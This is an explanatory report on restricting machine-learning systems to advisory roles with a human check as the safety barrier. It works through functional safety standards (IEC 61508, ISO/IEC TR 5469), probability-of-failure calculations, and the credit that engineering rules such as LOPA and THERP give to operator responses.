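# Restricting machine learning to advisory roles with a human as the safety barrier

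## What does it mean to keep machine learning advisory?

Machine learning is a way of building software by fitting a model to example data, rather than having an engineer write the rules. A machine-learning system is advisory when it recommends, warns or informs, and only a person can act on its output. Hospitals use such systems to mark suspicious areas on scans for a radiologist to judge. A chemical plant may use one to propose valve settings to the operator.

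Developers usually keep machine learning advisory because nobody can show that the model is safe enough to act alone. They leave the last step to a person, who confirms, rejects or overrides the output, and this human check becomes a safety barrier. The safety case, which is the written argument that a system is safe enough to operate, then has to include a numerical estimate of how much risk the check removes, as well as the fact that a person reviews the output.

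### Why learned models stay out of safety functions

Safety engineers start from the hazard, a potential source of harm. *Functional Safety* (Lundteigen, 2026), a set of lecture notes from the Norwegian University of Science and Technology, uses the example of a washing machine. The hazards are the rotating drum and the water, and the hazardous event is the door opening while the machine runs. A safety function is meant to bring equipment to a safe state, or keep it there, for one specific hazardous event. A lock that holds the washing machine door shut until the drum stops would be a safety function. *Functional Safety and AI technologies* (Egawa and Mariani, 2022) gives the emergency stop on industrial machinery as an example.

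The general standard for electronics or software that carry out such functions is IEC 61508, from the International Electrotechnical Commission. Lundteigen reads the current edition, from 2010, as not permitting AI. Her reasons overlap with those in ISO/IEC TR 5469, a technical report that the Bureau of Indian Standards published in India as *Artificial Intelligence — Functional Safety and AI Systems* (2024).

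Before writing ordinary safety software, engineers write down what the program must do, and they later check each part of the program against that document. With a learned model, the training data take the place of the specification, so engineers have no separate statements to check the model against. TR 5469 gives the example of a system that must detect every pedestrian on the road. That goal is easy to state, but someone then has to define all the forms a pedestrian can take, including a person in a wheelchair.

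Learning from data also makes it hard to repair one behaviour at a time. A model cannot learn what is missing from its data, and it may learn the rest imperfectly. Adding examples to fix one dangerous error can disrupt how the model handles other cases. Developers therefore cannot verify each safety measure separately, which they could do in conventional software.

Testing provides less assurance for a neural network than for a conventional program. A conventional program's structure roughly follows the structure of the problem it solves, so tests that exercise every branch of the code give some evidence about the situations the program can meet. A neural network's structure does not follow the problem in this way. Researchers have tried counting how many of the network's artificial neurons a set of tests activates, but *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models*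 (2026) points out that tests with a higher count do not necessarily find more faults.

Khlaaf (2023) argues in *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems* that the method used to estimate how often a valve fails doesn't suit a machine learning model, because the two fail in different ways. Hardware parts fail at random, at rates engineers know from records. Software failures are systematic, meaning they result from a design flaw and persist until someone changes the design. A developer can still usefully measure how often a model errs on a test set, but that rate applies to the mix of cases in the set, and conditions at a working plant or hospital drift away from that mix over time.

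These objections may not last. Lundteigen recalls that engineers raised similar ones in the 1980s, when programmable controllers were replacing hardwired relays. They said that the logic was less transparent, that faults could stay hidden for long periods, and that a small change might introduce new ones. It took the industry until 1998 to publish the first edition of IEC 61508, and programmable controllers now routinely run safety functions. Learned models could eventually be accepted for this work too. In the meantime, an advisory role lets a company use a model without claiming that the model is safe by itself.

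### Three arrangements that go by the name "advisory"

People use the word "advisory" loosely, for at least three arrangements. What separates them is mostly what happens when the person does nothing.

- **Confirmation.** The output takes effect only after a person approves it. An infusion pump displays a new dose rate, and the rate stays as it was until a nurse accepts the change.
- **Advice in view.** The person does the task on their own judgement, with the machine's output beside them. A radiologist writes the report while software marks suspicious areas on the screen.
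- **Override.** The machine proceeds unless a person stops it. A controller adjusts the cooling of a data centre while an operator watches.

*A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) divides a task into gathering information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out, each of which can be automated to a different degree. These stages help distinguish advice from confirmation and override. With advice, the machine helps with the first two stages and the person chooses the action. With confirmation, the machine chooses the action and the person decides only whether it is carried out. With override, the machine performs all four stages unless the person intervenes.

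That is why override is barely advisory. It fails the definition outright, since the machine can act and the person's silence counts as consent. An operator who is out of the room, busy with something else or ten seconds too slow has in effect approved the action. Under confirmation, the same absent operator blocks it. (Blocking is only safe where standing still is safe. A patient who needs the drug now is no better off for an unanswered prompt.)

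The power to override can also cause harm. The Bureau of Indian Standards text describes a driver who does not know there is black ice on the road, cannot see why the autonomous car is driving so cautiously, and takes the wheel.

Systems can also move from advising to direct control. In 2016 Google and its AI company DeepMind built a system that recommended cooling settings for Google's data centres, which operators then applied themselves. Two years later Gasparik, Gamble and Gao (2018), in *Safety-first AI for autonomous data center cooling and industrial control*, announced that the AI now controlled the cooling directly. A person could still take over if an action looked too risky, according to ITPro's *Google hands over data centre cooling controls to AI*. Google made the change because operators, who had praised the advice, found that acting on it took too much effort and supervision,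 CFOtech reported. This is one company's account of one system, and mistakes in cooling do relatively little harm. Still, the work that made the human check effective was the work Google wanted to remove, and other firms will have the same incentive.

### Wrong advice and missing advice

An advisory system can endanger people in two ways, and they ask different things of the person.

An advisory system may give a wrong recommendation, and a person who acts on it makes a commission error. To avoid this error, the nurse or operator has to find the fault in the recommendation, which is at least a well-defined task because there is a specific output to check.

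The machine learning system may also fail to warn of a real hazard. A person who fails to act because no warning came makes an omission error. With no warning to confirm or reject, the person has to find the hazard independently. Suppose a hospital's software flags 40 patients a day as possible cases of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, and leaves 800 unflagged. A doctor can review the 40, but guarding against omission errors also means monitoring the 800, which is much of the work the hospital hoped the software would relieve.

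A confirmation step protects only against wrong recommendations. Protection against missing ones depends on whether somebody still watches the patient or the plant directly, which is more likely when the system only displays advice and the person does the whole task anyway. Automation bias, the tendency to follow a machine's output instead of looking for and weighing evidence oneself, makes both errors more likely. A safety case needs a separate estimate for each error.

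### Putting a number on the check

A demand is an occasion on which a barrier must work to prevent harm. For the human check, a demand is a hazardous wrong recommendation, meaning one that would lead to harm if it took effect. Khlaaf stresses that a system can meet its specification exactly and still do harm, so an engineer who counts only departures from the specification will count too few demands.

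The probability of failure on demand (PFD) is the chance that a barrier does not work when it is needed. The risk reduction factor is one divided by the PFD. Lundteigen's example is a safety function with a PFD of 0.005, which fails on average once in 200 demands and so has a risk reduction factor of 200. If a demand comes once a year, the function fails to stop the hazardous event about once in 200 years.

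The person's PFD against wrong recommendations is the miss rate, the share of hazardous wrong recommendations that the person lets through. The basic sum follows:

harmful events per year = hazardous wrong recommendations per year × miss rate

An advisory model can still cause accidents even if it rarely gives hazardous advice and the operator catches most of it. Suppose a plant's model makes 20,000 recommendations a year, of which one in 10,000 is hazardous. The operator then has two hazardous recommendations to catch each year. If the operator misses one in ten, the plant has an average of 0.2 harmful events a year, or one every five years.

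The miss rate in this calculation has to be the rate for hazardous errors only. An operator may catch nearly every obviously wrong recommendation but far fewer of the plausible ones. If the plausible ones are the dangerous ones, an average over all errors will understate how often the operator misses a dangerous error. Omissions need a second calculation, which multiplies the number of hazards the machine fails to flag per year by the share that the operator also fails to notice.

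IEC 61508 sorts safety functions into four safety integrity levels (SILs). For functions that face less than one demand a year, the bands run as follows, as The 61508 Association's *SIL Calculations* (2024) sets them out:

| SIL | Probability of failure on demand | Risk reduction factor |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01 to 0.1 | 10 to 100 |
| 2 | 0.001 to 0.01 | 100 to 1,000 |
| 3 | 0.0001 to 0.001 | 1,000 to 10,000 |
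| 4 | 0.00001 to 0.0001 | 10,000 to 100,000 |

The standard uses dangerous failures per hour for functions that face more frequent demands. That measure suits equipment, which can break and stay broken until someone notices. A person makes a new judgment about each recommendation, so the miss rate per demand is still the natural measure even when demands are frequent.

When the barrier is a person, the SIL table can be used only as a scale for comparing reliability. A SIL also imposes requirements on hardware, software, working procedures and tools, and the standard covers only electrical and programmable technology. Lundteigen gives a mechanical relief valve a risk reduction factor of 10 in one calculation and notes that it would make no sense to assign it a SIL. Similarly, an operator with a miss rate of one in twenty falls within the SIL 1 band but is not a SIL 1 safety function.

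The risk reduction factor claimed for equipment has to be justified by calculation. The 61508 Association works through the example of a pressure protection function with three pressure transmitters, duplicated or triplicated electronics and two shut-off valves, either of which can do the job. With yearly tests that find every hidden fault, the factor is 777. Stricter assumptions about faults that disable several parallel parts at once lower it to 717. Allowing also for tests that miss some faults (15 per cent of those in the valves, for instance) lowers it to 295. All three results lie within SIL 2, and the hardware is the same throughout. Modest changes in the assumptions cut the factor by more than half, even in a field with published failure rates for valves.

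### The person alone, and the person with backing

The invented plant has one harmful event every five years. If that event is excess pressure in a tank, and the company will tolerate it once in 10,000 years, the remaining gap is a factor of 2,000. Lundteigen works through the same gap and gives two ways to close it. One is a single automatic safety function with a PFD below 0.0005, which means SIL 3. The other combines an automatic function with a PFD of 0.01 and a different kind of safety system, such as a relief valve, with a PFD of 0.05, because 0.01 × 0.05 is also 0.0005.

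The multiplication is valid only if the barriers are independent, so that a fault in one does not affect the others. A protection layer is a barrier that can stop the hazardous event on its own, independently of the event's cause and of the other barriers. A shutdown system can qualify if it has its own pressure sensor, but not if it uses the same faulty sensor as the model.

With this kind of backing, safety depends less on the person. Suppose the operator at the plant misses four hazardous recommendations in ten instead of one. With both automatic layers in place, the tank exceeds its pressure limit about once in 2,500 years. The company has missed its target by a factor of four and must repair its safety case. If the operator is the only barrier, the same miss rate leads to an accident roughly every 15 months.

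Google's cooling system had an automatic safeguard of sorts, since a local control system verified each of the AI's actions before carrying it out, but much medical advice has none. A drug pump with a fixed upper limit can stop a tenfold overdose even if the nurse accepts it. When a radiologist wrongly agrees with the software that a tumour is harmless, no automatic device can catch the mistake, so the radiologist's check is the only protection.

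Every figure for the plant depends on an assumed miss rate of one in ten. A real operator might reduce the risk by a factor of 100, 10, or barely 2. How large a factor can a safety case justify for a person who checks a machine?

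## Where do functional safety standards place advisory machine learning?

Before engineers can claim a risk reduction factor for the human, they have to settle how the standards classify the machine learning system. The main classification scheme is in clause 6.2 of TR 5469, which the Bureau of Indian Standards adopted. Technical reports contain guidance, not requirements, but Ladkin (2024) points out in *Functional Safety and Oracular Subsystems* that courts take such documents as a guide to how the profession sees its own practice.

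### Usage levels and technology classes

The scheme classifies AI along two axes, usage level and technology class. The usage level, which runs from A1 to D, describes how much influence the AI has on a safety function. The technology class describes how far engineers can rely on existing functional safety standards to develop and review the AI. Those standards are sufficient for Class I. For Class II, engineers need additional methods, which they can identify. For Class III, no known methods make up for what the standards lack.

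| Usage level | Role of the AI | Class I | Class II | Class III |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | Part of a safety-related system, and can make decisions automatically | Existing standards | Existing standards plus extra requirements | No adequate methods known |
| A2 | Part of a safety-related system, but cannot make decisions automatically (diagnostics, for instance) | Existing standards | Existing standards plus extra requirements | No adequate methods known |
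| B1 | Used only to develop the system; the resulting function can make decisions automatically | Existing standards | Existing standards plus extra requirements | No adequate methods known |
| B2 | Used only to develop the system; the resulting function cannot make decisions automatically | Existing standards | Existing standards plus extra requirements | No adequate methods known |
| C | Outside the safety function, but can affect it indirectly | Existing standards | Existing standards plus extra requirements | No adequate methods known |
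| D | Outside the safety function, and cannot affect it | Existing standards | Existing standards | Existing standards |

A simple learned formula can be Class I if engineers can check its numbers against what they know of the process. Deep neural networks are more likely to be Class II or III, although the code libraries that run them can be Class I.

For an opaque network, almost everything depends on which of the last two rows applies. At level C its developer may have no recognised method for showing that it is safe enough, while at level D the developer can apply the existing standards. Level D is also the only level that allows the model to keep learning while in use.

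An advisory model's level depends partly on whether the safety function relies on it, since there is no separate "advisory" level. Suppose a model watches a boiler and sounds an alarm, and the safety case relies on an operator hearing the alarm and closing a valve. The model makes no decisions, but the safety function depends on it, so A2 is the natural label. If a separate automatic device closes the valve regardless of what the model and the operator do, the model is outside the safety function and its level is C or D.

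André Steimers and Thomas Bömer criticized the scheme before it was final. In *Artificial intelligence in the context of functional safety*, published by KAN, a German commission on workplace safety and standards, they objected that the classes depend only on compliance with functional safety standards and not on the features of the technology. This is close to circular, since those standards barely deal with AI, which is why TR 5469 was written. The Class III column in the final text has the same problem, because it records that no adequate methods exist for models that were placed in Class III for that reason.

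Steimers and Bömer also complained that the usage levels ignore the actual risk of the whole system. Engineers partly address this by setting the required safety integrity level separately, based on the severity and frequency of the hazard. But the complaint holds for systems with no separate safety function, such as the radiologist's software, where a scale based on influence over a safety function is little help.

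### A forecaster for hydrogen leaks

*Uncertainty-aware AI-enabled framework for predicting hydrogen dispersion in confined spaces* (Flehmig, Lundteigen and Yin, 2026) claims level D for a design that shows how hard the boundary is to draw. The system is for bunkering, the transfer of fuel from the shore to a ship's tank. The fuel is compressed hydrogen, a colourless, odourless gas that can burn at concentrations in air between 4 and 75 per cent. The danger is a leak in the confined space where the fuel line meets the tank.

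The design includes an emergency shutdown that uses no AI. It closes valves and stops pumps when a sensor, or a voting group of sensors, detects hydrogen above the lower flammability limit of 4 per cent. Operators can also trigger it from a remote control room.

The advisory system runs alongside it. Once a sensor picks up hydrogen, seven small neural networks take ten seconds to estimate how fast the gas is escaping. A statistical model called a Gaussian process then forecasts how the cloud will spread, with a margin of uncertainty for each forecast. If the concentration is heading for the limit, the display recommends measures such as slower pumping, ventilation or water sprinklers, and the operator decides whether to take them.

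The argument for level D is that the shutdown and the adviser are separate. The shutdown uses conventional logic and, according to its designers, meets the required safety integrity level on its own. The adviser receives copies of the sensor readings and cannot act. A bad forecast might lead operators to ventilate unnecessarily or to do nothing when they should act, but the shutdown still triggers at 4 per cent. TR 5469 permits this reading because it allows "Level C or D" for a system that helps a human supervisor foresee the results of a decision.

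The argument for level C is that the forecasts could reduce demands on the shutdown system. Flehmig and colleagues want operators to act on the forecasts early enough to avoid a shutdown, which is costly and disruptive. TR 5469's example of level C is an AI technique that increases or decreases the demand rate on a safety system.

The demand rate matters because a shutdown system with the same PFD fails more often if it has to act more often. A hypothetical system with a PFD of 0.01 that faces one demand every two years fails to stop a hazardous event about once in 200 years. That would fall to once in 1,000 years if good forecasts cut the demands to one every ten years, and rise to once in 50 years if misleading forecasts increased them to two a year. At two demands a year, IEC 61508 would also no longer use PFD for the function.

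Forecasts could plausibly raise the rate. The networks were trained on few severe leaks and badly underestimated flows above 1 gram per second, so the forecast understates the danger when the leak is at its worst. An operator who would have slowed the pumps on seeing the sensor readings climb might wait because the display looks reassuring, and might also delay pressing the manual shutdown. If the safety case relies on manual shutdown, the forecasts are influencing the safety function itself.

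The forecasts are also fairly rough. When the Gaussian process worked from the estimated leak rate, as it would have to on a ship, its average error was about 2.5 percentage points of hydrogen, and the limit it is meant to warn about is 4 per cent. The test readings averaged about 10 per cent, so the error near the limit may be smaller. The team used 22 experimental leaks and 10 simulated ones in a 5.8-metre channel, and they call the result a proof of concept. They have no data on how operators would respond.

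A strict reading of level C, though, would include nearly every adviser on running equipment, because an operator who follows bad advice can push almost any equipment towards its limits. Level D would be left with programs such as one that forecasts the plant's electricity bill. A defender of level D could add that weather forecasts and training courses also change how often a shutdown system has to act, and nobody demands special assurance methods for those. The strict reading could also prevent the use of an adviser that would have stopped dangerous leaks, because its developer had no recognised way to assess it.

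Level C is still the better fit for the wording. Level D requires that the AI have no impact on the safety function. Level C expressly includes AI that provides extra risk reduction and whose failure is not critical to acceptable risk, which is nearly how Flehmig and colleagues describe their forecaster. They present level D as their own interpretation. Level D also spares them the difficult task of showing that the neural networks and the Gaussian process belong in Class II rather than Class III, which level C would require.

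Engineers could make the advisory label matter less by claiming no benefit from the forecasts in the safety case and designing the shutdown for the highest demand rate that misleading forecasts might plausibly cause. The system would then be safe enough even if the forecasts did more harm than good.

A shared sensor that reads too low gives the adviser wrong data and can delay the shutdown at the same time. The adviser didn't cause the fault, so this doesn't change its usage level. But the safety case cannot treat the operator and the shutdown as independent protection layers against a faulty sensor.

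Ladkin describes the kind of AI in TR 5469 as an oracle, a store of knowledge that other software queries. Its answers may be part of a causal chain that leads to a hazard, so engineers need to know which queries will come up and whether they can argue that the model answers them accurately. The hydrogen forecaster is weakest on severe leaks, the queries that matter most, and a usage level does not show this.

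His main criticism of TR 5469 is that the oracle picture fits only some AI. It does not fit adaptive control, in which a neural network helps steer an aircraft by sending commands to the control surfaces. This objection matters little here, because a system that only gives advice is much closer to an oracle. He also complained that TR 5469 did not define the key terms "model" and "algorithm". The text adopted in India defines "AI model" but still not "algorithm".

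### The person as supervisor

The human check comes up in clause 8.2 of TR 5469, under automation and control. A "supervisor" there is whatever validates or approves an automated system's decisions. It can be a technical device, such as a conventional controller that keeps the AI's output within safe limits, or a person. A person can intervene in critical situations, which is the override arrangement, or acknowledge the system's decisions, which is the confirmation arrangement.

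To help the person, the clause suggests adding a second system that works out the possible outcomes of a decision. For example, a simulator could show an operator what pressure a proposed valve setting would produce before the operator approves it. The second system would itself be at level C or D. If it is another learned model, it has the same classification problem.

Even with humans in the loop, the risk sometimes remains too high, and the humans can introduce new risks. For example, a driver on black ice may wrongly override the car's cautious behavior. A safety case that counts only the errors people catch will overstate the benefit of human checks, because it leaves out the correct outputs that people overrule.

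The clause offers no way to tell when human supervision is adequate or to estimate how often the supervisor fails. Guidance on human supervision is limited to a paragraph and a warning. There is far more on technical supervision. Clause 10 gives engineers designs to start from, including backup controllers, monitors that detect unfamiliar inputs, and mathematical methods for keeping a machine inside a safe region under stated assumptions.

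Clause 5 leaves another gap. It repeats the order of priority that IEC 61508 recognises for reducing risk:

1. Make the design inherently safe.
2. Add guards and protective devices.
3. Give information to users.

Functional safety belongs to the second step, and TR 5469 provides no method for AI in the first or third. An advisory model arguably belongs to the third, since it reduces risk only by giving people information. This is open to dispute, because that step more often brings to mind manuals and warning labels. Yet the same clause expressly includes non-technical measures in functional safety. An operator's response can therefore count as risk reduction, while TR 5469 may provide no method for the AI that prompts it.

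### What IEC 61508 contains on AI

The current edition of IEC 61508 deals with AI mainly in Part 3, which covers software. A table of design techniques there has a row for "artificial intelligence – fault correction". Sovrano and Masetti (2022), in *Foreseeing the Impact of the Proposed AI Act*, read this row as a recommendation against AI at SIL 2 or above. The row's title is narrower than their reading, since it refers to AI used to correct faults and doesn't mention models that detect pedestrians or forecast leaks. Steimers and Bömer found no usable information on AI in the standard. Lundteigen, as noted in the previous section, reads the edition as not permitting AI.

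These readings differ, but none gives a developer a way to get a learned model accepted inside a high-integrity safety function. Even an advisory model can fall under IEC 61508 if someone could be harmed by relying on its output. Sovrano and Masetti say the standard can apply to decision-support tools whose wrong results may affect safety.

The third edition of IEC 61508 is expected in early 2027, according to the 61508 Association's *Standards Development* page. Voting on Part 1, the general requirements, closed on 13 November 2026, according to the standard's project record.

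The new edition adopts technology classes. The draft scope of Part 1, which the British standards body BSI published in *Functional safety of electrical/electronic/programmable electronic safety-related systems*, includes Class I software, but includes Class II only in combination with the additional requirements of ISO/IEC TS 22440. For Class III, it mentions only that engineers can apply safety integrity levels to the hardware that runs the software. BSI's matching item for Part 3 names Classes II and III but doesn't make clear on what terms. Neither scope mentions usage levels, so we can't tell from them whether the hydrogen forecaster is at level C or D.

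TS 22440, the planned successor to TR 5469, is a technical specification, so it can contain requirements. According to *Artificial intelligence*, a project notice from the German standards body DIN, Part 1 will set out requirements for use alongside existing functional safety standards. BSI's *New Work Item Proposal* describes Part 2 as guidance, and Part 3 will give examples of application.

The specification is not finished. The ISO/IEC project record shows that comments on the committee draft of Part 3 closed on 11 April 2026, and in October Flehmig and colleagues still described the specification as a committee draft. The new IEC 61508 could therefore be published first and refer developers of Class II software to requirements that are not yet final.

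Advisory systems may not gain much from it. The scope in the DIN notice covers AI inside a safety function, conventional safety functions that protect a system using AI, and AI as a development tool. The hydrogen design could come under the second category because a conventional shutdown protects the ship, and that would help engineers assess the shutdown. But the scope has no separate category for AI that informs a person, the same gap as in TR 5469.

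The new edition of IEC 61508 contains a little more about people. According to the IEC summary of changes, Part 1 now includes human factors, but only in the requirements for hazard and risk analysis. A draft of Part 4 (IEC, 2025) defines human error to include both actions people take and actions they omit. According to a note in the BSI text, a person can form part of a safety-related system, but the standard does not consider the related human factors requirements in detail. An engineer may therefore include an operator in a safety function, but will have to find the probability that the operator fails elsewhere, for instance in the rules that process plants use for alarms.

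## How much credit do engineering rules already give a human response?

Process plants have long counted operators who respond to alarms as safety barriers, usually claiming a probability of failure on demand (PFD) of 0.1, which is a risk reduction factor of 10. This is the obvious figure to use for a person who checks machine-learning advice, but it applies only under certain conditions.

### Layer of protection analysis

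Engineers usually credit an operator through layer of protection analysis (LOPA), a simplified method that estimates risk to the nearest power of ten. They first estimate the frequency of the initiating event, the failure that could start an accident. They then multiply that frequency by the probability of failure on demand (PFD) of each protection layer and compare the result with the frequency the company will tolerate.

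*Operator Actions and Interventions In Functional Safety* (Rajeshkumar M., 2026) works through the example of a tank that feeds a pump. About once in ten years, an operator closes the tank's inlet valve by mistake, the level falls and an alarm sounds. If nobody responds, an automatic trip should stop the pump before its seal leaks. The company will tolerate one leak in 1,000 years. If the alarm response has a probability of failure on demand (PFD) of 0.1, the operator will fail to stop the falling level once in 100 years, so the trip also needs a PFD of 0.1. Without any credit for the operator, the trip would need a PFD of 0.01. An engineer who wrongly credits the operator will therefore install a trip that is ten times as likely to fail as it should be.

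The example may make this mistake. Rajeshkumar M. requires that someone other than the person who caused the problem respond to it, but the same operator seems to close the valve and then respond to the alarm. If so, the trip needs the lower PFD.

### What the operator's response has to satisfy

*Human Response IPLs and Human Error Prevention IPLs (beyond administrative controls)* (Bridges, Dowell and Massello, 2026) sets out conditions drawn from the guidelines of the Center for Chemical Process Safety (CCPS), an American industry body. British guidance lists much the same conditions.

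**Independence.** In 2005 a tank overflowed at the Buncefield fuel depot in England, and the resulting fire caused losses of about £1 billion. *Using Alarms As An Independent Layer of Protection (IPL)* (2013) reports that a level sensor had failed, so the high-level alarm that relied on it never sounded. A separate switch that should have shut off the flow also failed. The Process Safety Leadership Group's *Safety and environmental standards for fuel storage sites* divides an alarm function into the sensor, the device that announces the alarm, the operator, and the equipment the operator uses to respond. The function is fully independent only if none of these plays a part in the initiating event or in another protection layer.

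The rule extends to colleagues. Bridges and Clark (2011), in *LOPA and Human Reliability*, assume that if one member of a workgroup makes the initial mistake, nobody else in the group, including the supervisor, can count as protection against it, because people who work together come to trust each other. They normally allow an exception if enough time or distance separates the mistake from the colleague's response, or if the alarm keeps repeating.

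A human response needs a clear trigger. Britain's Health and Safety Executive (HSE) says in *Control systems* that safety alarms should look different from other alarms, have the highest priority and stay in view while active. This guidance draws on EEMUA 191, an alarm guide from the Engineering Equipment and Materials Users Association. *Designing issues of the alarm system in context of functional safety* (Kosmowski, 2015) cites the guide's suggested limit of one alarm every ten minutes in normal operation. If more than 100 alarms arrive in the ten minutes after a major upset, operators are very likely to stop using the alarm system.

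**Written instructions.** In its list, HSE calls for a written response that is simple, obvious and invariant, so that the same alarm always leads to the same action. Bridges and colleagues give the operator a little more discretion by recommending a troubleshooting guide with a step for deciding whether the alarm is real, because nobody can predict exactly what state the plant will be in. But a response that requires the operator to diagnose a novel fault cannot count as a protection layer in LOPA.

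The operator needs enough time to notice the alarm, diagnose the problem, plan a response and carry it out before the process passes the point of no return. Bridges and colleagues allow five minutes for the decision in a simple process and ten in a complex one. If the operator has less than 15 minutes in total, expert judgement alone can't justify a probability of failure on demand (PFD) of 0.1, and the site needs a calculation or its own data.

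**Feedback.** The same extra support is necessary if the operator cannot see whether the response is working.

**Drills and audit.** Three companies, in the United States, Canada and Malaysia, tested their operators by handing them cards that described an alarm and timing the response. Operators responded correctly and in time in all 98 tests, which covered 12 different responses. Average times ranged from about 2 to 7 minutes, against limits of 10 to 30 minutes. The drills didn't test whether operators would notice a real alarm, because the cards told them about it. Bridges and colleagues suggest doubling the error rate seen in drills to allow for the stress of a real event, but the rate here was zero, so doubling it has no effect. They expect a first audit of the whole arrangement after about a year and further audits every five years.

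### Why the usual figure is 0.1

Bridges and Clark estimate that an operator would fail to respond correctly about 5 per cent of the time if training, workload, fatigue and every other human factor were ideal. Layer of protection analysis (LOPA) works in powers of ten, so analysts normally round this up to a probability of 0.1.

The equipment can also fail, which accounts for the rest of the margin. *Using Alarms As An Independent Layer of Protection* gives examples in which the hardware alone has a probability of failure on demand (PFD) of 0.045, or 0.024 with safety-rated components. An operator with a PFD of 0.05 and ordinary hardware together fail on about 9 per cent of demands. A PFD of 0.1 therefore describes a well-prepared operator with a good alarm, and even a perfect operator could not achieve a total of 0.01 with either set of hardware.

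Operators can be much less reliable under ordinary conditions. Kosmowski compared two versions of an alarm system using SPAR-H, a method from the nuclear industry that starts with a basic error rate and adjusts it for factors such as stress and poor procedures. The estimated chance of operator error was 0.5 with the existing system and 0.05 with better procedures and displays. The 2013 alarm paper similarly recommends a PFD of at least 0.5 where nobody has shown that the alarm system performs acceptably. The American Institute of Chemical Engineers (AIChE) applies the typical 0.1 only when the action is simple and well documented.

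Company practice varies more widely than these arguments justify. *Benchmarking Industry Practices for the Use of Alarms As Safeguards* (2013) reports on a survey of more than 200 safety practitioners around the world. Some companies gave alarms no credit, while others allowed a factor of up to 100. Bridges and Clark attribute the refusals partly to the difficulty of estimating human error and measuring it at a particular site.

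### The ceilings

IEC 61511 applies the principles of IEC 61508 to the process industries. Following that standard, the Process Safety Leadership Group accepts a probability of failure on demand (PFD) no lower than 0.1 for an ordinary alarm function, counting the operator and the equipment together. A company that wants to claim a lower PFD must treat the whole arrangement as a safety instrumented function, which has to meet the standard's formal requirements, and estimate the chance of human error in noticing, diagnosing, planning and acting. HSE's *Operator Response within Instrumented Safety Functions*, written for inspectors, uses the same threshold, expressed as a risk reduction factor of 10.

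Some guidance allows more credit than that. HSE treats a failure probability of 0.1 as typical for an operator in a well-designed system and 0.01 as the best achievable with exceptional care. Kosmowski's summary of alarm requirements, which appears to draw on the 2007 edition of EEMUA 191, advises against claiming a probability below 0.01 for any operator action, even a simple one with several alarms. The guide's fourth edition, *Alarm Systems* (2024), still has a section on taking credit for alarms.

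| Guidance | Usual PFD | Lowest PFD |
|---|---|---|
| IEC 61511, as applied in *Safety and environmental standards for fuel storage sites* | 0.1 for an ordinary alarm function | Below 0.1 only as a safety instrumented function, and never SIL 2 |
| HSE on control systems | 0.1 for the operator | 0.01 for the operator |
| EEMUA 191, as summarised by Kosmowski | 0.1 or higher with a standard alarm system | 0.01 for any operator action |
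| CCPS guidelines, as described by Bridges and colleagues | 0.1 | 0.1 in LOPA |

HSE's 0.01 is compatible with the Leadership Group's refusal of SIL 2. SIL 2 allows a PFD of at most 0.01, and an operator who fails once in 100 demands would reach that limit even if the sensors and valves never failed.

Engineers who need a human error rate for a new kind of task will get less help from the second edition of IEC 62508, the general standard on people and dependability, than from the first. *Guidance on human aspects of dependability* (IEC, 2025) puts less emphasis than the 2010 edition on human error and methods for determining error rates, and more on how an organisation can support people in their work. The new edition doesn't withdraw the 0.1 figure, which comes from other documents.

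### A person who checks someone else's work

Checking a recommendation is only loosely similar to responding to an alarm, and is closer to one worker checking another's work. THERP, the Technique for Human Error Rate Prediction, has figures for this kind of checking in Sandia National Labs' *Handbook of human-reliability analysis with emphasis on nuclear power plant applications* (final version, 1983).

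| Type of check | Chance that the checker misses the error |
|---|---|
| Routine check, using written materials | 0.1 |
| Routine check, without written materials | 0.2 |
| One-off check, with something to put the checker on the alert | 0.05 |
| Check in which the checker takes an active part, such as making a special measurement | 0.01 |
| Second checker on a routine task | 0.5 |

Each of these figures has an uncertainty factor of five in either direction, so the true value for a routine check with written materials could plausibly be anywhere from 0.02 to 0.5. THERP has separate formulas for cases where the checker is likely to repeat the first person's error.

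The Process Safety Leadership Group provides no standard figures for checking, and leaves them to a specialist to justify case by case. It asks why the checker would spot an error that the first person did not, and works through three mistakes with a manual valve:

- The worker forgets to open the valve. If finishing the job is what prompts the check, nobody calls the checker.
- The worker opens the wrong valve. If the worker tells the checker which valve to look at, or both rely on the same faulty drawing, the check is worthless.
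- The worker opens the right valve only partly. The checker needs to be able to see something that the worker could not.

If the company has no convincing answer, it should claim no risk reduction. The group also warns that workers may take less care when they know someone will check.

### How car makers credit the driver

ISO 26262, the functional safety standard for road vehicles, credits people at an earlier stage, when engineers rate each hazardous event. They rate how severe the harm could be, how often the car is in a situation where the failure matters, and how easily the driver or others could avoid the harm (controllability). Together the ratings determine an automotive safety integrity level (ASIL), which runs from A to D (strictest).

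| Controllability | Share of people who could usually avoid harm | ASIL for the most severe harm in the most common situations |
|---|---|---|
| C3 | Less than 90 per cent | D |
| C2 | 90 per cent or more | C |
| C1 | 99 per cent or more | B |

The thresholds match HSE's figures for operators, since 90 per cent success is a PFD of 0.1 and 99 per cent is 0.01. But the credit is a less demanding set of requirements for the car's electronics, not a factor to multiply. Under the standard, engineers have to show that ordinary drivers could cope without the practice a plant operator would have had for the particular failure.

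That assumption can be reasonable when the driver feels the failure. A car that pulls to the left gives its driver an immediate reason to steer right. A doctor who reads a plausible but wrong dose on a screen gets no comparable signal that something is wrong.

### Does the credit carry over to machine-learning advice?

A check on a machine-learning recommendation meets some of the conditions for alarm responses fairly easily, but it tends to fail the most important ones.

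| Condition | Does a check on machine-learning advice meet it? |
|---|---|
| Independence from the cause | Often not, because the person and the model may rely on the same data |
| Clear trigger | Usually not, because right and wrong recommendations look alike |
| Written instructions | Partly: they can cover how to reject a recommendation, but seldom how to recognise a bad one |
| Enough time | Often, if waiting is safe and the workload is moderate |
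| Feedback | It varies: a plant operator may see the pressure rise within minutes, while a radiologist may not learn of a missed tumour for months |
| Drills | Yes, if the company inserts recommendations it knows to be wrong |
| Audit | Yes, if the system records what people accept and reject |

The biggest difference is what prompts the human to respond. An alarm is itself a sign that something may be wrong, but a request for approval comes with every recommendation. In the invented plant from the first section, the model makes 20,000 recommendations a year, two of which are hazardous. That is one recommendation every 26 minutes, comfortably within EEMUA's suggested alarm rate. But if the company treated each request for approval as an alarm, 9,999 out of 10,000 would be false alarms. HSE advises against having an alarm for anything that does not deserve the operator's attention.

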